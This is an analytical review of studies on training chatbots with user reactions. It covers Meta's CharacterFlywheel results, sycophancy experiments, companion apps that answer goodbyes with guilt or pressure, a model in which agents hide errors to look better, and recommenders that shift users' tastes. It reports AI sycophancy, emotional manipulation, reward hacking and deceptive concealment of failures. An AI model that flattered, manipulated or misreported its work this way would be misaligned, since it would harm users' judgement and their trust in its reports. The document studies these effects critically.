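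The table gives the results for the eight versions after the launch. An asterisk means the 95% confidence interval excludes zero. The last two columns show how often the reward model scored the new version's response higher than the old one's, on prompts from users and from internal testers.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Preferred, user prompts | Preferred, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
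| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7%* | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1%* | +3.8%* | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5%* | +18.2%* | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9%* | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1%* | +19.4%* | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8%* | +11.2%* | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0%* | 55.7% | 50.3% |

In *CharacterFlywheel*, breadth and depth both rose in six of the eight versions, and both gains were statistically significant in four. The paper claims gains in both for seven versions, but each measure rose in a different set of seven. Its confidence intervals are sounder than those in Meta's heart experiment because each observation is one user's total rather than a single message.

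Depth counts only active users, so a version could increase it by putting off people who would have sent only a message or two, without making anyone chat more. Breadth usually rose as well, so this probably isn't the main reason depth increased.

Some of the gains also came from image generation rather than better conversation. Version 9 introduced image generation on request, which alone raised breadth by 1.7%, about the version's entire gain. Version 10 let the chatbot decide when to create an image, and the paper names this as the main driver of engagement in that version.

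### The version that went too far

Version 12 is a real-world example of the curve that Gao and colleagues measured in the laboratory. On prompts from users, the reward model scored its responses higher 70.7% of the time, the highest figure for any version, yet users' activity fell in depth and hardly changed in breadth. On internal prompts the figure was only 43.7%, because the training had overfitted to the prompts it used.

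Meta concluded that the reward model should prefer a new version less than 65% of the time, and ideally about 60%. The published results don't support such a precise limit. Versions 11 and 14 were among the most successful, yet both exceeded 65% on user prompts, although the paper states that versions 13 to 15 all stayed within the limit. The gap in preference rates between the two sets of prompts is a better warning sign, since it was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for any other version.

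Meta also found that newer data helped. It trained two models from the same starting point, one on prompts from the latest version's conversations and one on prompts from earlier versions. The model with newer prompts did better by 10.6% in depth and 1.6% in breadth. Reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to 23 September 2024 agreed with annotators on only 50.3% of the live-chat comparisons in the 18 October batch, which is about chance. After training on that batch as well, it agreed on 64.4% of them.

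### Side effects of training for engagement

Version 7, the last before the launch, did worse than the standard Llama model of the same size on all the benchmarks in the paper's comparison. It scored 50.5% on a difficult mathematics test, compared with the standard model's 68.0%, and 66.6% on a programming test, compared with 86.0%. Later versions recovered part of the loss in mathematics, but the programming score fell further, to 55.8% in version 14. These losses matter less in a product meant for casual conversation, and other qualities improved. The share of responses that violated a character's instructions dropped from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8.

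The share of responses with positive sentiment rose from 47% to 63% between versions 1 and 8. The chatbots overused stock phrases such as "OMG", which appeared in about 4% of responses, and Meta had to remove them from the training data.

Retraining on live conversations can reinforce a model's stylistic habits even if the reward doesn't favour them. In an experiment with emojis, Meta removed them all before the reward model scored the responses, so using them couldn't earn a higher score. The average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The prompts came from earlier conversations that already contained emojis, and language models tend to imitate the style of the preceding text. If the new model's conversations then supply the next round of prompts, the habit can grow again. Meta then cleaned up the prompts as well as the reward.

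The paper tracks refusals, formatting and preachy language, but not whether users were better off or became dependent on the characters. It counts longer conversations as a success, regardless of why they were longer.

### Coding and social chat

User feedback is easier to check in coding than in social chat, because part of the result doesn't depend on the user's opinion. Cursor can compare users' reactions with whether the code compiles, passes its tests, or needs repairs a month later. In social chat the conversation is the product, and there is no similar test of whether it went well. *CharacterFlywheel* makes the same contrast.

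Even paid annotators gave Meta a weak standard for judging reward models. In an experiment with three annotators per pair, the main type of reward model matched a randomly picked annotator's choice only about 60% of the time. When all three agreed, it matched their choice about 71% of the time. Much of what makes a conversation engaging is a matter of taste, so the developer often can't tell whether a reward model is mistaken or users differ.

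Rewards can also differ in how they treat the user's time. Tab gets a higher reward for showing nothing than for showing a suggestion that the user will probably reject, and a good coding agent finishes the job so that the programmer can move on. Neither of CharacterFlywheel's measures rewards ending a conversation at the right moment.

*AIGQ* (Xu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that suggests searches on the homepage of Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. The model learns from lists that start with the search a user clicked, followed by searches that the existing ranking system scored highly. Its reward in reinforcement learning includes that system's prediction of how likely users are to click, so the new model also inherits whatever the old system had learned from years of clicks. Alibaba can check whether a click leads to a purchase, which is a firmer result than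 a longer chat, though a purchase doesn't show that the buyer needed the item.

The advantage of coding depends on what the company rewards. The dissatisfied follow-ups that users send Composer are reactions to a conversation, much like those of social chatbot users. An agent could reduce them by fixing the bug, or by assuring the programmer that it had. Cursor also trained Composer 2.5 on communication style and describes it as "more pleasant to collaborate with". Rewarding pleasantness can favour reassurance over candour unless something else checks the work.

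Jackson and colleagues expect that agents will soon work for hours before they return to the user. They argue that feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. But a programmer who receives several hours of work at once will probably read less of it line by line and rely more on the tests and the agent's own summary.

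## Whether users reward what serves them: studies of 2025 and 2026

Training on user ratings would do little harm if people gave high ratings only to answers that benefited them. Advice and companionship can't be checked with automated tests the way a program can, so researchers have to measure the benefit separately and compare it with what users liked. Several teams did this in 2025 and 2026 with real people, whereas earlier laboratory work used simulated users.

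### Advice that people liked

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice about quarrels. They first gave 11 language models 2,000 Reddit posts in which other readers thought the poster had behaved badly. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States tested the effects of such support. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes of this kind and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. According to the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), one version of GPT-4o was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them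 as the opposite. The first version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial products do.

Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table shows how much higher or lower the group that got the endorsing reply scored than the group that got the critical one.

| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
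| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Willingness to repair combined the intentions to apologise, to make things better, and to change something about oneself. The difference also appeared in participants' messages to the other person, in which 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after an endorsing one.

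People therefore preferred the replies that made them less willing to mend a quarrel. Many didn't recognise these replies as flattery, and participants called the endorsing chatbot objective or fair about as often as the critical one. In the second experiment, endorsement had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective.

These experiments had no neutral chatbot, because people often took neutral replies as mild approval. The table therefore compares approval with condemnation, and can't show how much either changed people's responses compared with getting no advice. In the third experiment, nobody established who had been right. If a participant had done nothing wrong, they owed no apology, and the critical chatbot gave them the worse advice. The first two experiments largely avoid this problem, since Reddit readers had already judged the behaviour.

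Even a small gap in ratings can matter in training. The published margin of error for the third experiment implies that a random member of the endorsed group gave a higher rating than a random member of the criticised group about 59% of the time, counting ties as half. If users chose between two such replies in the same proportion, training on their choices would take a model from endorsing half of its users to endorsing 97% of them, according to the calculation applied earlier to GPT-4o's side-by-side choices, again with $\beta = 0.1$.

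### Thumbs on conversations that may weaken judgement

Cheng and colleagues paid their participants and asked every one of them for a rating. In a product, only the people who choose to click supply ratings. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied such clicks at Anthropic. (Sharma also led the 2023 study of sycophancy.) They looked for conversations that could weaken a user's judgement in one of three ways:

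- The chatbot confirms a false or doubtful belief, such as a theory that the user's colleagues are spying on them.
- The user leaves moral judgements to the chatbot, for example whether a partner is a bad person.
- The user lets the chatbot make or script personal decisions, such as the wording of a break-up message.

Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, graded each risk from none to severe. In 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025, the first of the three risks was severe most often, in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and in under 1% of those on software development.

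The ratings came from a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average rated conversation. This held for all three risks and across topics.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had already happened. When users had adopted a false belief, the share of thumbs-ups was still above average. Most of these users went on believing it and so had no reason to complain. The share was far below average when users had acted against their own values on the chatbot's advice, or had taken over a moral judgement that wasn't really theirs. The method partly produced this second result, because the team recognised many of these cases by expressions of regret such as "I should have listened to my own intuition", and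 someone who writes that is unlikely to click thumbs-up. Still, the result suggests that ratings can record a harm once the user has noticed it.

The data can't prove that the risky replies caused the thumbs-ups. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. People who want confirmation may also rate more generously in general. In experiments that fill part of this gap, Cheng and colleagues assigned the replies at random and found a preference in the same direction.

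Sharma, McCain and colleagues then checked whether one of Anthropic's reward models also favored risky replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited such replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the reward model to pick among the answers. Picking from more answers barely changed the share of risky ones selected. The developers had trained this reward model for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, so a broader standard can apparently avoid amplifying what users like. However, this standard didn't make risky replies much less common either, and the prompts were artificial.

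Among rated conversations, the share with these risks rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. The team can't say why, but one of its possible explanations is that as models make fewer plain mistakes, fewer people click to complain about them, and personal conversations make up more of the remaining feedback. If that is right, a better model will receive a larger share of its ratings in conversations where approval is a poor guide to what serves the user.

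### Goodbyes that keep people talking

Unlike a thumbs-up, a longer conversation doesn't record the user's opinion, and the user may not have enjoyed it. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user and say goodbye 200 times in each of six companion apps. In five of them, the companion responded to an average of 37% of goodbyes with guilt, temptation or pressure, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never used these tactics.

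The audit doesn't show where this behaviour came from. Training on engagement could produce it, but so could a designer's instructions or the fiction from which a model learned to play characters. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, even though its 2023 labels, which marked the last replies of every conversation as bad, would have encouraged clinging.

To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 participants chat for 15 minutes with a companion they had built on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a farewell and received one of six replies, chosen at random. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one exchange of this kind from an imaginary app and rated from 0 to 100 how inclined they would be to stop using it.

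| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Inclination to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 45.6 |
| "Before you go", there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43.0 |
| The companion grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 73.8 |
| It demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60.2 |
| It asks whether the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 47.9 |
| It says that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70.0 |

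The paper's headline figure is that engagement rose by up to 14 times. Only the number of messages rose by nearly that much, while time spent rose about sixfold, to a minute and a half. Of the participants who wrote back after a manipulative reply, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, and many answered out of politeness.

An experiment with 1,160 people tested the "one more thing" reply again. The reply raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 but didn't change how much people expected to enjoy a longer conversation, so a company would be wrong to take the extra messages as a sign of enjoyment.

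The effect on people's opinion of the app depended on the tactic. Neediness, demands and physical restraint all made people significantly more inclined to quit. The "one more thing" reply, which kept people longest, didn't, even though they rated it as more manipulative than an ordinary farewell. The comparison may understate how much this reply put people off, because the ordinary farewell in the opinion experiment was a curt "Okay. That's all for now", which may itself have put people off. The two experiments also used different people, so they don't show what the people who stayed thought of the app afterwards.

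### How use can rise while its value falls

A company could make this mistake even if it cared only about its users' interests. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan model a platform that wants to make its users as well off as possible but can observe only how much they use it. These users make choices in the moment that conflict with what they want on reflection. More use can then make them happier or less happy, depending on how the platform changed its content to increase use.

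A simplified example with invented numbers shows both cases. Someone opens a chatbot with a question, and the answer is worth 6 points to them after they subtract the cost of their time. After every reply, impulse makes them continue with probability $p$. A session then has $1/(1-p)$ replies on average, and $p/(1-p)$ of these come after the first. If each extra reply is worth $e$ points on reflection, the value of the session is

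$$V = 6 + e\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each extra reply subtracts a point for a person who only wanted the answer ($e = -1$) and adds a point for a person practising a foreign language ($e = 1$).

| Chance of continuing | Replies per session | Value to the person who wanted an answer | Value to the language learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 80% | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 85% | 6.7 | 0.3 | 11.7 |
| 90% | 10 | −3 | 15 |

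The company sees only the number of replies, which is the same for both people as long as both keep using the chatbot. As the chatbot becomes harder to leave, the first person's sessions lengthen and lose nearly all their value. At 90%, their value is negative. If this person thinks clearly when deciding whether to open the app, they now stop opening it. In Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model, changes likewise raise engagement steadily until users suddenly go "cold turkey".

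Return visits would be a very late sign of the problem, because the person loses over 90% of the value of each session between the first and third rows but still has a reason to come back.

### A month of use

The experiments on advice and goodbyes lasted minutes. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and MIT, included a 28-day randomised trial. Close to 1,000 people used ChatGPT under different settings, with a focus on its voice mode. The researchers also searched over 3 million ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues and surveyed over 4,000 users.

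A small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the most emotional cues. In the trial, talking to ChatGPT by voice had mixed effects on people's well-being, which varied with how they felt at the start and how much they used ChatGPT in total.

A trial of this kind can support a causal claim about whatever the researchers assigned at random, such as voice, but not about the amount of use if participants chose that themselves. Lonely people may talk to ChatGPT for longer because they are lonely, which would produce much the same figures as if long conversations had made them lonely. To separate the two, researchers would have to assign people at random to more or less use. The survey is even weaker evidence of cause, since it records what users think about a product they chose. These main findings concern well-being and amounts of use, so they don't settle whether the replies people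 liked were the ones that helped them.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues cite two other randomised trials of sustained use, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues. Neither found a discernible long-term benefit to people's well-being, but Luettgau and colleagues report that people readily followed a chatbot's personal advice. If people follow advice that does them no measurable good, their willingness to follow it is poor evidence that it works. However, the lack of benefit doesn't mean the advice was harmful, and people can have reasons to ask for advice other than improving their well-being.

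### Evidence that users can judge

User approval can mislead, but the thumbs-ups for BlenderBot, Anthropic's preference data and programmers' reactions to code all contained information about quality that a developer would lose by ignoring such feedback.

Even the experiments on advice contain some evidence of this kind. In the live chats, people rated the endorsing chatbot's quality 0.46 points higher than the critical chatbot's, or about 9%. The critical chatbot must therefore have averaged around 5 out of 7, although it treated people's behaviour as morally unacceptable. Most people evidently don't dismiss criticism as worthless. Developers might close the remaining gap by pairing criticism with warmth and an explanation, much as explained corrections usually scored higher than sycophantic replies in the 2023 study of Claude 2's reward model.

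Users also seem to dislike manipulation when they notice it. In the experiment with the imaginary app, how manipulative people found the goodbye most consistently predicted whether they wanted to quit or warn others. Users' public mockery of OpenAI's HH update fits this. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people might stop preferring sycophancy once they can see it, just as they lose trust in a friend whose compliments turn out to be insincere.

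They didn't test this directly, but in the second experiment they tested a simpler disclosure, telling some participants that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. People who believed it came from an AI rated the same text 0.64 points lower for quality and were less inclined to return. Yet the endorsement changed their view of the dispute just as much. A label can therefore lower ratings without protecting users' judgement. A warning that the chatbot tends to agree with everyone might work better, because it would tell users what is wrong with the advice as well as who wrote it.

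### The choice of a warm chatbot

Some adults knowingly want an affectionate, agreeable chatbot, as the demand for GPT-4o's return showed. Counting every such preference as a mistake would be presumptuous. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which AI companions relieved loneliness. Sharma, McCain and colleagues concede that high ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to someone else, and that adults sometimes freely enter relationships in which they give up authority. Their definition of harm depends on the person's own values, so a user who defers to a chatbot and would endorse doing so on reflection isn't necessarily worse off.

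This argument is stronger for a warm tone than for automatic agreement. In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues wrote each reply in two styles, one friendly and personal and the other neutral and machine-like. The style had no significant effect on whether people thought they were right or wanted to repair the relationship. The endorsement made the difference, so a developer could offer warmth without endorsement, and a cooler tone wouldn't make sycophantic advice any safer.

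Consent also requires that people know what they are choosing. Someone who asks for a cheerful companion has chosen a tone. The participants who called a chatbot objective when it endorsed them thought they were getting an outside view, and they had not agreed to go without one. The other person in the quarrel, who may never get an apology, had no say in the choice.

### Whether later ratings would help

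OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction makes sense only if people judge better with time. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Sharma, McCain and colleagues asked anyone to rate the same conversation again weeks later, so their results are only indirect evidence on this question. They suggest that delaying the rating would help with some harms but not others.

Asking users for a later rating should help where the consequences are visible. Some people who sent messages that Claude had drafted regretted it at once, and others presumably would after a few days. A later rating could record this delayed regret, which an immediate thumbs-up would miss. But a user who still believes in a conspiracy that the chatbot confirmed would probably approve a second time, and someone who never apologised and lost a friend might blame the friend.

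Return visits are a weaker remedy, because in all three experiments on advice, people said they would be more likely to return to the adviser that endorsed them. People may not act on these intentions, but they agree with the ratings. In the experiments on goodbyes, a company that measured users' inclination to quit would have seen a reason to avoid needy or threatening replies. But a company that selected for long conversations and low inclination to quit would have kept the "one more thing" reply, which did best on both.

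A direct test would have people rate the same conversations immediately and again after a month, then compare both ratings with an outcome that doesn't depend on their opinion. For advice about a quarrel, the researchers could ask the other person how it ended. The later ratings would be useful for training if they predicted that outcome better than the first ones. A company would still have to correct for missing answers. People who had stopped using the chatbot because its advice went badly would be the least likely to respond, and without them the later ratings would be too high.

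## How training on user reactions differs from customers choosing products

Customers choosing between finished products slowly filter what companies have already built. If a developer uses their reactions as a reward in training, what they like becomes part of the training goal. Training on reactions is faster and more detailed than filtering through customer choice, but the filter isn't always safer, and a developer has more control over a reward than over its customers.

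### Three routes from users to the model

Customers can cancel, but most keep paying for months. Search Engine Land cites credit card data showing that 89% of ChatGPT subscribers were still paying one quarter after their first purchase, and 74% after three. Someone who cancels is judging the whole product against its price and its rivals, so the company has to guess which answers put them off. An A/B test takes days or weeks and holds the price fixed, but it still compares averages over whole versions. In training on user reactions, a reward can apply to a single response, and at Cursor it can affect the released model within about five hours.

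| Route | Typical delay | What users judge | What reaches the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers stay or leave | Months | The whole product | Whatever staff conclude from it |
| An A/B test picks a version | Days to weeks | One version's average | At most 3 bits, with eight candidates |
| Reactions become a reward | Hours to weeks | One response or conversation | At most about 470,000 bits per million labels |

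A bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes/no question, so choosing one of eight versions conveys at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. Five such choices in a year would convey at most 15. A yes/no label that is positive with probability $q$ carries at most

$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits. For $q = 0.1$ this is 0.469, which gives about 470,000 bits for a million labels. Rare reactions carry much less. At the natural rate of hearts on Meta AI, about one in a thousand, a million labels carry at most 11,400 bits.

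By the same measure, customers' decisions carry a lot of information. If 26% of a million subscribers cancel within three quarters, the million decisions to stay or cancel carry up to 830,000 bits. But a cancellation isn't tied to any particular response. A company could link each cancellation to that customer's conversations and train on the result, but that would turn a market signal into a user-signal reward.

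If users pick the better of two responses 60% of the time, each choice conveys at most about 0.029 bits about which response is better, so a million choices convey at most about 29,000 bits. The actual total is lower because many choices convey the same information, for example that people like a warm tone.

The number of bits also doesn't measure how much behaviour changes. Choosing between a candid model and a flattering one takes one bit, yet OpenAI's choice of HH in April 2025 changed the answers that hundreds of millions of people received. A million labels change nothing if the developer gives them no weight. The extra information matters because it can specify behaviour in more detail. Three bits can't specify a model that encourages only gullible users, though an A/B test can select one that training has already produced. Training on labels for individual conversations can produce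 such a model, as Williams and colleagues found with simulated users.

The slower routes also involve people's decisions. Staff who read A/B results or lose customers learn more than which version won, and before building the next version they can consider whether users should get what they want. They may not do so, but training on user reactions applies a reward to each response without giving anyone that chance.

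### Faults that users can't see

Users can react only to what they perceive. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what training favours as a result. In one of its examples, users give ChatGPT a thumbs-up without seeing the web pages it read.

Write $G(s)$ for the true value of everything the model did, $s$, and $O(s)$ for the part that the user sees. The user forms a belief $B$ about what happened and judges the work by its expected value under that belief:

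$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid O(s)\big)\,G(s')$$

Standard training maximises this apparent value. Lang and colleagues prove that if the behaviour that looks best to users differs from the behaviour that is best, it has at least one of two faults. Either users overestimate it more than they would overestimate the best behaviour, or the model sacrifices real results to make its good work more visible. An agent that fills the screen with logs to show it did its job has the second fault.

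This example, modelled on one of theirs but with invented numbers, shows how an agent can benefit from hiding an error. The agent tries to install some software and succeeds half the time. A success is worth 6, a failure with an error message is worth −2, and a failure without one is worth −3 because the user doesn't know what to fix.

- If the agent reports errors, its work is worth $0.5 \times 6 - 0.5 \times 2 = 2$, and this is also how it looks.
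- If it hides errors, its work is worth $0.5 \times 6 - 0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$. A user who sees an empty log suspects a hidden failure with probability $p$ and otherwise assumes that the agent never tried, which is worth 0. The work therefore looks worth $3 - 1.5p$.

Hiding errors looks better whenever $p$ is below two thirds. Users would have to be very suspicious before training favoured honest reports.

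Collecting more ratings can't show how much users would mind the agent arranging to hide errors, because a successful installation looks the same to them whether or not it did. Lang and colleagues show that this ambiguity can remain even when the developer knows exactly what users see and believe. Still, in their four small simulations, allowing for users' limited view led to the best behaviour three times, though they put one of those down to luck, while standard training never did.

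Customers also buy on appearances, so the market has the same weakness. But a customer can leave months later after discovering a fault, and reviewers or courts may get involved. Users who give an immediate thumbs-up do so before any of this can happen. A company that wants to hide a defect also needs someone to think of a way to do it, whereas training can find a way by trial and error.

Agents increase the amount of work that users don't see. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI has extended its "dots", agents that act without being prompted, to the $20-a-month plan. Each dot browses the web on its own remote computer. Users confirm every payment but may know little about the search that led to it.

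### Training on buyers' choices

El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when choices in a market become the training signal in *Moloch's Bargain*. Two small open models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family, wrote sales pitches for real products. Twenty simulated customers compared two pitches for each product, and each model trained on the pitch that most of them preferred. A second method also trained the models to predict the customers' stated reasons. El and Zou ran similar experiments with election campaigns and social media posts.

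Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The exception was the Llama model's false claims on social media, which became less common. With the second method, the share of the Llama model's pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. The published figure of 14% is the relative increase, which amounts to about three extra pitches across 1,024 test products. The increase in the Qwen model's invented claims is stronger evidence, because the share of its social media posts containing them rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or by about 32 posts.

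El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions from the Llama model to real people, who preferred the trained model's version 56% of the time, so the preference learned from simulated customers carried over to people. But sales and misrepresentation were only loosely related. With the first method, the Qwen model's misrepresentations rose by over half while its sales hardly improved. Some of the harm may have been a side effect of the training rather than the reason customers chose those pitches.

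### Changing the users

A system rewarded for people's reactions can also increase its reward by changing the people. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a news recommender that has to predict clicks. It can learn what readers like, or it can make readers more predictable, for instance by driving away those whose tastes are hard to guess.

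Krueger and colleagues tested when training finds the second kind of solution. In one simple game, a learner can take an extra half point now or give it up to add a full point to the next round. The training counted only the current round, so the learner was supposed to take the half point, and with ordinary training it nearly always did. They then trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest fifth. The learners now often gave up the half point, although the reward in each round was the same as before, because selection favoured those that had improved their own future circumstances.

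This is a reason not to treat selection as the harmless option. A company that A/B tests several versions, keeps the winner and builds the next versions from it does something similar. If one version makes users more dependent, that dependence improves its results during the test. The effect should be much weaker in practice, because it grew with the number of learners and the frequency of selection, and companies compare only a few versions at a time.

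Training without such selection wasn't always safe either. One standard algorithm failed the test in three of five runs. A learner that had given up the half point in one round tended to do so again in the next, so the algorithm credited the current choice with the benefit of the previous one. The same problem could arise with a chatbot. A user who has grown attached to it over several weeks might rate everything generously, and training would then credit whatever habits the chatbot has that day.

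Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service with 20 recommenders. Selection among the recommenders made their predictions more accurate, but it also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. Because the simulation was designed to allow such changes, the only finding about them is that selection sped them up.

The proposed remedy is to rotate the learners between environments, so that none of them benefits from the changes it has caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. Rotation in an A/B test would mean moving users between versions, which conflicts with measuring long-term effects such as day-30 retention.

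### Longer horizons

Rewarding a system for long-term engagement gives it a stronger incentive to change its users. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated people whose tastes shifted with what they saw. People with certain tastes chose more predictably, and a recommender could engage them more. One recommender maximised immediate engagement and another maximised long-term engagement. The table shows how well the items people chose matched their tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

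| Recommender | Tastes at the time (engagement) | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender was the most engaging because it had moved people towards tastes that were easy to satisfy. What they ended up choosing had no value by their original tastes. The penalty in the last row adds the other two scores to the reward. It largely solved the problem, but engagement was 30% lower than with the unpenalised long-term system and lower even than with the short-term one, so a company would have a commercial reason not to use it.

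The penalty also worked when Carroll and colleagues estimated people's tastes from records of past choices, as a real company would have to. The estimates overrated the unpenalised system, putting its total across the three scores at 7.17 when the true total was 3.36, but they still ranked it below the penalised one.

This complicates OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Users can express regret in a later rating, but that rating also rewards a chatbot for having changed their preferences. Some changes are welcome, as when a good teacher changes what students enjoy. The penalty discourages these changes too, because it doesn't distinguish education from manipulation.

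So far this is an argument about incentives. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting that rewarded shifting people's tastes, and they warn that real users are more complicated. Neither simulation shows how strongly a chatbot's training changes real people's preferences.

### A limit to the taste for flattery

If users don't want ever more flattery, training on their reactions should stop adding it at some point. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence for this reply. In the study, 1,500 participants made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

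Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this difference could be due to chance. Even the ordinary chatbot gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings about a fifth of a standard deviation closer together. This was apparently because its answers contained enough information new to users to outweigh the flattery.

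Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the experiment's opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All of them favoured the user's side, but sycophancy did not increase significantly among models released since 2024. If user feedback were making models across the industry steadily more flattering, an increase should have been visible.

This is strong evidence against a simple race to the bottom. It is weaker evidence that training on reactions is harmless, because Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have tuned their models to the level of flattery users like best. The trend also mixes companies that train on user reactions with any that don't. And most of the decisions barely involved the participants' self-image. Cheng and colleagues found the opposite preference in advice about personal quarrels, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may do more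 harm in such areas. The point at which users stop preferring more flattery probably depends on the topic, and it may be much higher for someone who wants to hear that a break-up wasn't their fault.

### What the developer controls

A company can't stop its customers from wanting flattery, but it can give their approval less weight in the next training run, or none. It can also penalize sycophancy or reward approval only when an answer is correct. This is an advantage over the market, where a company that makes its chatbot more candid may lose customers to a rival.

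There is good evidence that such control works. Meta's chatbot said goodbye less often when hearts had less weight, Cursor corrected two kinds of reward hacking by changing how it scored them, and OpenAI measured much less sycophancy in GPT-5 after adding a penalty. There is less evidence that companies use it in time. OpenAI found the problem with HH only after releasing it, and a developer can't correct a fault it hasn't learned about from its tests or its users.

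Customers' choices can still influence how a model is trained when the developer controls the reward. If a company trains three versions with different weights on user approval and releases the one that brings the most people back, its users have chosen the weight.

Another reply is that user approval affects models much less than rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests or a mathematical answer is right. This is well supported for Composer, since Jackson and colleagues call simulated coding tasks the primary way of training such models. Outsiders can't verify it for ChatGPT because OpenAI hasn't published how much weight it gives each reward.

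User approval can supply a small share of the total reward and still decide how a model behaves on some topics. Suppose nine in ten training prompts are math and code problems that a program can check, and the rest ask for personal advice. If users' approval is the only reward on the advice prompts, it determines everything the model learns from rewards about giving advice. Developers usually have other rewards for advice too, so the real case is less extreme. Good habits from the checked tasks might also carry over to advice, but the safety training that Williams and colleagues tested barely carried over to therapy chats.

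### People who rate and people who pay

A reward built from user reactions doesn't quite match the market's preferences, because most people who can rate ChatGPT's answers don't pay for it. Mediasat reports that in December 2026 OpenAI had over 100 million paying users, including those on business plans, and more than 1.2 billion weekly users, so about 8% paid. In February, 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT user base surges 350% in 18 months* reported more than 50 million consumer subscribers and over 900 million weekly users. Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026) reports over 9 million paid business accounts that month, which brings the paying share to between 6% and 7%.

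If free and paying users rate answers equally often, more than nine in ten ratings come from people who have bought nothing. The reward then reflects free users' tastes more than paying customers'. Business sales widen the gap between who buys and who rates, since the manager who buys a licence may never use the chatbot, and the employees who use it didn't choose it. If a contract keeps a business's conversations out of training, neither the manager nor the employees contribute to the reward.

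The gap between users and paying customers is well documented, but no published study compares a model trained on paying users' reactions with one trained on everyone's. The gap also doesn't make the reward any safer, because people who pay nothing can enjoy flattery as much as subscribers do.

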